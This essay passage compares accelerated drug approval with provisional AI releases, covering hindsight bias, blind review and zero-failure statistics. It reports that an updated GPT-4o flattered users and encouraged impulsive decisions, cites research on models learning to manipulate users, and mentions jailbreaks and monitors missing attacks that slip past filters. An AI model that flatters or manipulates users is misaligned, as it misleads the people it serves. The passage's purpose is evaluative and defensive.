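Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024* lists a new power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days, and the law, as printed on govinfo, requires the FDA to publish those reports. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, one ground for withdrawal is that a company failed to carry out its study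 "with due diligence", so a company can lose its approval for never finishing the trial as well as for failing it.

The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pepaxto's confirmatory trial missed its main goal, and patients taking it appeared to die sooner than those on the comparison drug. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count 231 days from the proposed withdrawal to the final decision, against 30 months for Makena. The process was faster partly because an advisory committee had already considered the drug. It still took more than 60 meetings, according to Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

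### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include the company's bioweapon classifiers and more than 100 security controls to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as the weights.

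Anthropic's policy required these protections for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model could give such help, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. It would keep evaluating the model and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

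The word "precautionary" may understate Anthropic's obligation. Anthropic also said in its announcement that its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. On that wording, the uncertainty itself was a reason Anthropic had to act.

The decision also differs from accelerated approval. Makena stayed on sale while the question about it was open, whereas Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 led it to keep extra safeguards in place. If Anthropic never resolved that uncertainty, the public might keep more protection than it needs. The burden would fall mainly on Anthropic, which had to pay for the additional computing, and on users whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked.

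A closer parallel is Anthropic's claim that its safeguards worked. The company believed they made the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse, but warned that the first version of the safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect". Attackers it had invited before release had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic had identified fixes. It planned to find others after release by paying people to report them, running slower and more accurate checks on past conversations, and watching online forums and black markets. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of each discovery. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't give a date for a final verdict on the safeguards or say how many successful attacks would lead it to withdraw the model.

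Other developers soon had to make similar claims. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that by August OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so the models' safety depended on safeguards rather than on the models lacking those abilities. The post credits Anthropic and OpenAI with decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not with a complete safety case. It found almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards and describes xAI's claims as dubious.

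### Safety cases that change after release

If evidence is going to keep arriving, developers need a way to update the safety case, which is the argument that a model is safe. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, adapts a method from the car industry. The developer links claims in its safety case to measurements it can repeat after release, and sets a limit for each measurement. When a measurement crosses its limit, software identifies the parts of the argument that depend on it, and people review them.

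The developer might test the live weapons filter on 1,000 known attacks every week. If the filter blocked only 930, the system would flag both the claim that the filter blocks 95% and the overall conclusion that the risk of misuse is low. The developer would then have to repair the filter or withdraw the conclusion.

Such a system can catch only the failures it measures. A weekly test through the public version of Anthropic's models would not have revealed that the bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors. The developer would also need to check that data is arriving from everywhere people use the model, and treat missing data from any of those places as a failure.

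### Legal duties at release and afterwards

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI models (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before a signatory puts one of the most advanced models on the EU market, it must assess the most serious risks and conclude that they are acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one.

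After release, the signatory has to monitor the model and update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents within deadlines ranging from 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

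California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish its risk assessments by the day of release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let any official order a model's withdrawal.

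Unlike accelerated approval, neither set of rules requires a developer to name a missing study and finish it by an agreed date. The EU code comes closer, because a company has to renew its safety argument even if nothing has gone wrong.

### When provisional release is defensible

A provisional release is easiest to defend when the developer states the gap in its evidence, the possible harm is reversible, monitoring can detect a failure, a deadline is set for the missing proof, and someone has the power to order withdrawal. The record of provisional drug approvals suggests that each of these conditions is harder to meet than it looks.

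People may miss the gap even when it is stated. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reports that FDA guidance lets the labels of some drugs, such as those for cancer, name only the surrogate endpoint, while other labels may have to mention the benefits not yet established. But one of the Makena advisers said that people expect any drug the FDA approves to be safe and effective. Similarly, Anthropic stated plainly that it had not determined how dangerous Opus 4 was, but a customer who saw only that the model was on sale might reasonably have assumed that somebody had.

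Withdrawing a drug protects future patients but can't undo harm to earlier ones. At the Makena hearing, the FDA's drug centre cited a study that linked the active ingredient to cancer in children exposed to it in the womb, though the study had limitations and the risk remains uncertain. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes, but it can't recall instructions that a terrorist has already copied or weights that someone has stolen, and whoever holds the weights can easily disable the safeguards. Provisional release therefore suits a hosted chatbot much better than a model whose weights anyone can download. Patients who take an unproven drug also accept the risk for themselves, usually because they are seriously ill, whereas the victims of a biological weapon would have had no say.

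Ordinary use may not reveal a failure. Women who took Makena and delivered on time had good reason to think it had worked, and some told the hearing so. Only a comparison with a placebo showed that just as many would have delivered on time without it. Monitoring an AI model has a similar weakness if the attacks that get past the filter also get past the monitor. The better the monitor is at detecting failures, the more a period without alerts can prove. Deliberately attacking the live system is a better substitute for a trial than waiting for complaints, because the developer can count the results.

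Confirmatory trials have often missed their deadlines. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 104 of 278 approved applications still had incomplete trials in 2022, and that 35 of these had missed a planned completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Starting trials early helps. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs that lost their approval did so after a median of 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. AI developers would need to be far quicker, because hardly anyone would still be using a model by the time a three-year study of it ended.

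The FDA had the power to order withdrawals throughout Makena's history but seldom used it. By February 2024 it had forced only three drugs with accelerated approval off the market or out of an approved use against the company's wishes, and otherwise relied on companies to withdraw them. The decision to withdraw Opus 4 was initially up to Anthropic, which was also earning money from the model.

### Whether provisional permission becomes permanent

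Critics of provisional release expect the permission to remain in place after the reasons for it are gone. Once a product is on sale, its maker earns money while the proof is outstanding, and users come to depend on the product. The missing study also becomes harder to run. The patient representative at the Makena hearing said that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than enter a trial that might give her a placebo. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a chatbot would be just as reluctant to give it up.

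AI developers can also base one provisional judgement on another, by rating a new model as no riskier than a predecessor for which they never supplied the missing evidence. They may also change their rules in the meantime. In 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped an earlier commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous, arguing that holding back wouldn't make the world safer while competitors continued.

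Defenders can find a partial answer in the drug record. Regulators or companies have resolved 234 of the 344 accelerated approvals, and most of the others are recent. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, also reports that use of several cancer drugs fell after their confirmatory trials failed, without waiting for the regulator to stop doctors from prescribing them. But this happened because the trials were finished and their results were clear and public, so it offers no reassurance when a developer never does the study.

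A stronger reply would be to make permission for an AI model lapse at the deadline unless the developer had produced the evidence. A drug with accelerated approval, by contrast, stays on the market until the FDA acts, which gives its maker a reason to delay. Automatic expiry would sometimes take a useful model away from people because a study ran late for innocent reasons. A milder rule would cap the number of users until the evidence arrived, so a developer who wanted more customers would have to finish the study first.

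## Whether people who know the outcome can judge the earlier evidence fairly

People who review a provisional release usually know how it turned out. The advisers at the Makena hearing knew that the second trial had failed, and someone who reviews a weapons filter a year after release will know whether attackers got past it. A reviewer has to set that knowledge aside to judge the original claim by the evidence at release. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s and found that people mostly can't do it, although estimates of the resulting error vary widely.

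A reviewer who knows the outcome can make two different errors. Hindsight bias leads the reviewer to misjudge how probable the outcome was beforehand. Outcome bias leads the reviewer to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the information behind it is the same. A reviewer with outcome bias may get the probability right and still mark the decision down because it ended badly.

### Experiments on hindsight

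Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave 367 Israeli students short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One was the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, and each group was told a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

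In one run of the experiment, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more probable when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

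The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had become cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who knew no ending rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who believed the British had won and 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Some of this could be reasonable learning, since news of a Gurkha victory is evidence about how well the British fought in mountains. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, the error was 8.7 points. A reviewer who asks what a developer should have expected at release has much the same task as this last group.

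Two large reviews of later research found that knowing an outcome has a modest effect on how probable people judge it to have been. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it probable. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

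A replication database, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Both failed replications also examined symptoms of depression, and the wording of their reported results is almost identical, so they may not be independent. The bias probably exists, but its strength may vary by population and task.

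Even a modest bias can change many verdicts when the decision depends on a threshold. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge that might get blocked and cause a flood. They told participants that the city needed the precaution if the probability of a flood was above 10%, so someone whose estimate rose only from 8% to 12% would reach a different verdict. Of the people who judged the question before any flood, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of those who saw the same evidence and also knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it.

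### Experiments on outcomes

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave raters the probabilities so that they didn't have to estimate them. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but they had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

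A student might suspect that the doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people about bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing else to know. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Scores also varied with how a declined bet would have turned out. A man who took the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

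This finding held up well in a registered replication of the heart case, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023). Each of the 692 participants saw only one ending. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether people should take the outcome into account. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 participants said that people shouldn't, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Since most participants accepted outcomes as a standard, an organiser who wants reviewers to judge only the evidence available at release can't assume that they will understand the task that way without an explanation.

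Professional experience does not reliably prevent either bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 181 doctors and medical students, and 86 of them showed outcome bias on medical questions. Senior doctors showed less of it than students on simple bets. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had anaesthetists review accounts of other anaesthetists' work that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The proportion who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one in the account. Their task closely resembles an expert panel's review of an AI incident.

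### Why it happens and what helps

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes several reasons why an outcome seems more predictable once people know it. They connect the outcome with what they already know, and the facts that fit become easier to recall than the facts that don't. They also look for an explanation, and a good one makes the outcome seem inevitable. If the explanation comes easily, they mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was predictable.

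Motives also affect how people judge a failure in hindsight. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control of a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders are more likely to say they knew it all along. After an AI incident, the developer's account and its critics' accounts may therefore be biased in opposite directions, and an evaluator can't correct for this by believing only one of them.

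Warning people about hindsight bias, by itself, has usually done little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the flood evidence, the outcome and an instruction to avoid hindsight, and 56% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew the outcome but didn't get the instruction. Fischhoff's students also did little better when he told them to ignore the outcome. Research on how people judge auditors has found somewhat more encouraging evidence that simple instructions can reduce outcome bias.

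A better remedy is to make reviewers explain how things could have gone differently. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, clinicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Two or three alternatives seem to be the most that people should attempt, because someone who struggles to think of ten may conclude from the difficulty that the actual result was inevitable.

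Guilbault and colleagues are less optimistic, because in their set of 95 studies, those that tried to reduce hindsight bias found no less of it than the others did. This average combines all the methods that researchers tried, so it may hide differences between them. Still, it is a good reason to keep the outcome from reviewers, which is more reliable than a technique they apply to themselves after learning it.

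### When an outcome is fair evidence

In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be relevant when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. A bad result is then some reason to suspect that the hidden information contained a warning. In *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992), they ask when this kind of inference is justified, and criticise other researchers for calling it a bias without showing that it was one.

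Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their argument was a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions cause bad outcomes and this outcome was bad, the decision was bad. Lipshitz is right that the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. But if bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, a bad outcome makes it more probable that the decision was bad, and an evaluator with little other information should take that into account.

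An invented example shows how much this can matter for AI. Suppose that 20% of developers with an impressive system card also have an unresolved warning in their private test logs. Their safeguards fail within a year 30% of the time, and the safeguards of the other developers fail 5% of the time. For an outsider who has read only the system card:

- P(hidden warning | failure) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.60
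- P(hidden warning | no failure) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

The outsider is therefore right to become much more suspicious after a failure. An auditor who has read the logs already knows whether they contain a warning, so the failure gives the auditor no new information about that. If the auditor then thinks less of the developer's original reasoning anyway, that may well be outcome bias.

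A developer that keeps its evidence private gives outsiders a legitimate reason to judge it by results. It can't fairly complain that they are using hindsight while it withholds the records that would let them judge it better. Fisher and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment on evaluating people who predicted bankruptcies. Knowing the outcome influenced evaluators less if they could observe how the predictor had reached the decision.

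### Language models as reviewers

A language model used to judge old evidence may also show hindsight bias. Malberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Anthropic already uses a Claude model to review part of its risk report.

A model's training data may also include the outcome. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked models to forecast economic figures from periods that their training data covered. The models could often recall the actual figures, even when instructed to use only information from before a given date. Removing names wasn't reliable either, because the models were good at identifying the company a text described. If a model is trained in 2026, its training data probably includes a great deal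 about the AI incidents of 2025, so it can't review them as if they were new.

One solution is to use a reviewer model whose training data end before the release. Researchers can also test a model reviewer more thoroughly than a human one, by giving fresh copies of the model the same evidence with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, and measuring how much their verdicts differ.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

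On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May the company described what it had known before release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

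| What OpenAI had before release | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Standard offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed |
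| Internal discussion of sycophancy in GPT-4o | Staff had known about the general risk for some time |
| Changes to training | One new reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later said this was "the wrong call". It also said that the testers had been hinting at something important. That may be true, but Fischhoff's students also saw the British officers' caution as important once they believed that the British had won. If users had been happy with the update, hardly anyone would remember that a few testers had disliked its tone.

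How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 10% if they also feel uneasy about 40% of the sound updates, or to about 46% if they feel uneasy about only 5% of them. OpenAI could look for this rate in its records of earlier updates, but outsiders can't.

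Going by what OpenAI has published, the testers' doubts weren't decisive, because they were vague and two other kinds of evidence pointed the other way. But the doubts were still a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what felt wrong.

The criticism that OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy is stronger, because it relies less on hindsight. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had trained models on simulated user ratings and found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users. So OpenAI, which was about to reward its model for users' approval, had specific reasons before release to check for flattery. The trial with users couldn't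 replace that check, since people who enjoy flattery would give a flattering model good ratings.

The lesson people draw depends on which explanation they accept. If they decide that the testers had obviously found the problem, the lesson is to listen to testers. If nobody had clearly identified it, the company also needs a better test. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. OpenAI drew both lessons, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers looked good.

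### GPT-2 and the harm that didn't come

People who know the outcome can judge a warning just as unfairly as a reassurance. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI reported, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 propaganda did not become widespread after the full release either.

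In February 2019, few people had seen a program write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. GPT-2 now looks weak beside today's models, and many people treat the episode as a false alarm. At release, OpenAI had evidence that the model could produce plausible text, but little evidence that anyone would use it for large-scale deception, or that this would be cheaper than paying people to write. That evidence supported the claim that misuse was possible much more strongly than any claim that it was likely.

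OpenAI mostly made the weaker claim. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. If it thought there was a 10% chance of serious misuse, it also thought there was a 90% chance of none. Some researchers said within days of the announcement that the danger was exaggerated. They deserve more credit than people who reached that conclusion in 2020, because they said so before they could know the result.

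OpenAI's decision to hold the model back can explain why nothing happened for part of 2019, but not why nothing happened after November, when anyone could download it. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. The delay did give OpenAI and its partners time to study misuse and detection, which was worth something even if the danger was small. Whether that justified restricting other researchers' access for nine months depends on how much the restriction held back their work, which we can't judge from the lack of incidents afterward.

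### A sealed file and reviewers who don't know the result

If people can't reliably ignore an outcome, an organiser can arrange for them not to know it. Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor who testifies, after seeing a later X-ray with an obvious tumour, that a colleague should have spotted it in an earlier one. A fairer test would be to mix the earlier X-ray with those of healthy patients and ask other doctors to read them all. Reviewers of AI safety claims could work in a similar way:

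1. On the day of release, the developer gives an independent custodian a copy of its evidence. The file contains the exact claim, all test results including bad ones, the testers' written doubts, a list of tests that the developer considered but didn't run, and the reasons for releasing. The custodian publishes a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.
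2. Within a few weeks, before much is known about the model in use, a first panel reads the file. Each member privately records how probable the claim is on this evidence, describes two or three ways in which it could prove false, and names any inexpensive test that is missing. The custodian seals these answers too.
3. If the claim comes into dispute later, a second panel reads the file without learning what happened. The custodian mixes it with files from other releases, most of which went well. Otherwise an invitation to review a file would itself suggest that something had gone wrong.
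4. The custodian then opens the first panel's answers and reveals the outcome. Investigators check whether the developer had relevant evidence that it left out of the file.

The first panel is more useful for famous cases. Anyone who followed the news in 2025 would recognize the GPT-4o file even with the company's name removed, but a panel that met on 26 April could have judged it without knowing the outcome. The panel's list of missing tests would also help settle what the developer should have known. If several members had asked for a sycophancy test after reading about the new reward, nobody could dismiss the criticism as hindsight. If none had, critics would have to explain why the developer should have seen a need that the panel missed.

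The custodian could add a third panel that reads the same file and knows the outcome. Suppose 30% of the blind reviewers and 60% of the informed reviewers call a claim unsupported. Bias may explain some of the gap, but the informed reviewers may also have inferred that something is missing from the file. If so, they should say what they think is missing, so that investigators can look for it in the developer's records.

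A developer may leave embarrassing evidence out of the file, or stop its testers from writing down their doubts. Blind reviewers can't detect this, because a carefully edited file looks much like a complete one. The investigators in the last step therefore need access to the company's original logs and messages, and the power to penalise it for omissions even when the model has caused no harm.

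## What clean tests and quiet months can show

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still misjudge how much evidence a clean test provides. The invented chatbot's 500 clean test conversations are weak support for a claimed rate below 1 in 10,000, because a chatbot with sixty times that rate could, with a little luck, have produced the same result.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every conversation has the same probability p of containing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

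(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought the rule to doctors' attention. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

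For the chatbot, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, and the claimed limit is 0.01%. The developer would need about 30,000 clean conversations to bring the bound down to the limit. If one conversation produced a harmful answer, the bound would become 4.74/n and the developer would need about 47,000 conversations.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but 500 conversations barely distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations would complete all 500 without one 95% of the time, and a chatbot with ten times that rate would do so 61% of the time.

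The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent, that reviewers catch every harmful answer, and that testers behave like real users. If ten testers wrote the 500 conversations as variations on 50 ideas, the sample may be little more informative than 50 independent conversations, and the bound rises towards 6%. If reviewers catch only 80% of harmful answers, the test needs a quarter more conversations for the same bound. If the testers were polite, the result is weak evidence of how the model responds to rude users.

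*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the rule's pessimism grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose reviewers check the 500 conversations for five kinds of harm and find none. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% for each kind, and the five bounds add up to 3%. But applying the rule once to all five kinds together gives a bound of only 0.6%, because none of the 500 conversations contained any of them.

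An evaluator may know more than the test result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such knowledge openly as a prior probability, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an evaluator thinks that the good record of the developer's earlier chatbots is worth 20,000 clean conversations with the new one. The 500 tests bring the total to 20,500, and the bound falls to about 1 in 6,800. That is much closer to the claim but still short of it, and readers can see that nearly all the support comes from the earlier chatbots.

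### When a clean result is strong evidence

A fairly small test can be quite informative about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, should shift an evaluator's opinion between two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. The table converts some of the results into odds.

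| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | Favours the lower rate, 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate, 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | Favours the lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | Favours the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | Favours the higher rate, 1.9 to 1 |

In the first row, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a chatbot with the higher rate would usually have failed about five times. The chatbot's claim falls in the last row, where a clean test is almost no evidence and one harmful answer would be more informative. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard and found them large enough for frequent harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

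A failed attack by a skilled team can be much stronger evidence of safety than clean results on a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attack then favours "safe" by 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failed attack would favour "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. A developer that reports a failed attack should therefore say how the same attackers fared against other models, including some with known weaknesses.

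### Test flights and test miles

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to catch reliably. If a chatbot fails badly once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of including a failure (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000), so the developer would probably miss it. If the public then held 10 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about once a day.

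Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Aviation regulators want the most critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could do that much testing. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs side by side. The combined failure rate can be calculated from the individual rates only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impossible amount of testing.

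Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if software has run for some time without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that the software will run for a decade without one.

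Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same fleet could show the equivalent for injuries in around two months.

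Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven enough to produce strong outcome evidence about injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), compares those miles, driven without a human driver, with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). By September 2025 the company had driven about 127 million miles, still less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock said was needed for evidence about deaths.

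This crash record is more useful to evaluators than most outcome evidence about AI because crashes are hard to hide, American regulators require companies to report them, and police records provide a benchmark for human drivers. But cars with a good crash record can still have a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases, caught by cameras on its buses, of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software. Injury statistics could not have exposed the problem because nobody had been hurt.

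A popular chatbot gets far more use than Waymo's cars, but a harmful answer doesn't leave visible damage the way a crash does. The user may not report it either, since they may be pleased with it or have been trying to get it.

### Silence as evidence

Engineers who assess chemical plants sometimes hear in review meetings that the rate of some accident is zero because it has never happened. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), a talk at a process-safety congress, addressed this problem. The rule of three replaces the zero with a more sensible figure, but it assumes that any accident would have been noticed, which is often the weakest assumption for an AI model in use.

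Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly released model has a serious hidden fault, and then hears of no problem for six months. Let q be the probability that someone would have found and reported the fault in that time if it existed. By Bayes' rule,

P(fault | silence) = 0.10 × (1 − q) / (0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.90)

If a developer has a 30% chance of finding an existing fault within six months, six months without finding one lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.2%. If the chance is 95%, they lower it to 0.55%. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether six quiet months are weak or strong evidence without knowing how good the developer is at finding faults.

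Waiting longer helps if each period brings a new chance to discover the fault. If q is 0.3 for each six-month period, two quiet years would lower the probability to 2.6%. But if the monitoring can't detect the fault at all, the probability is still 10% after two years.

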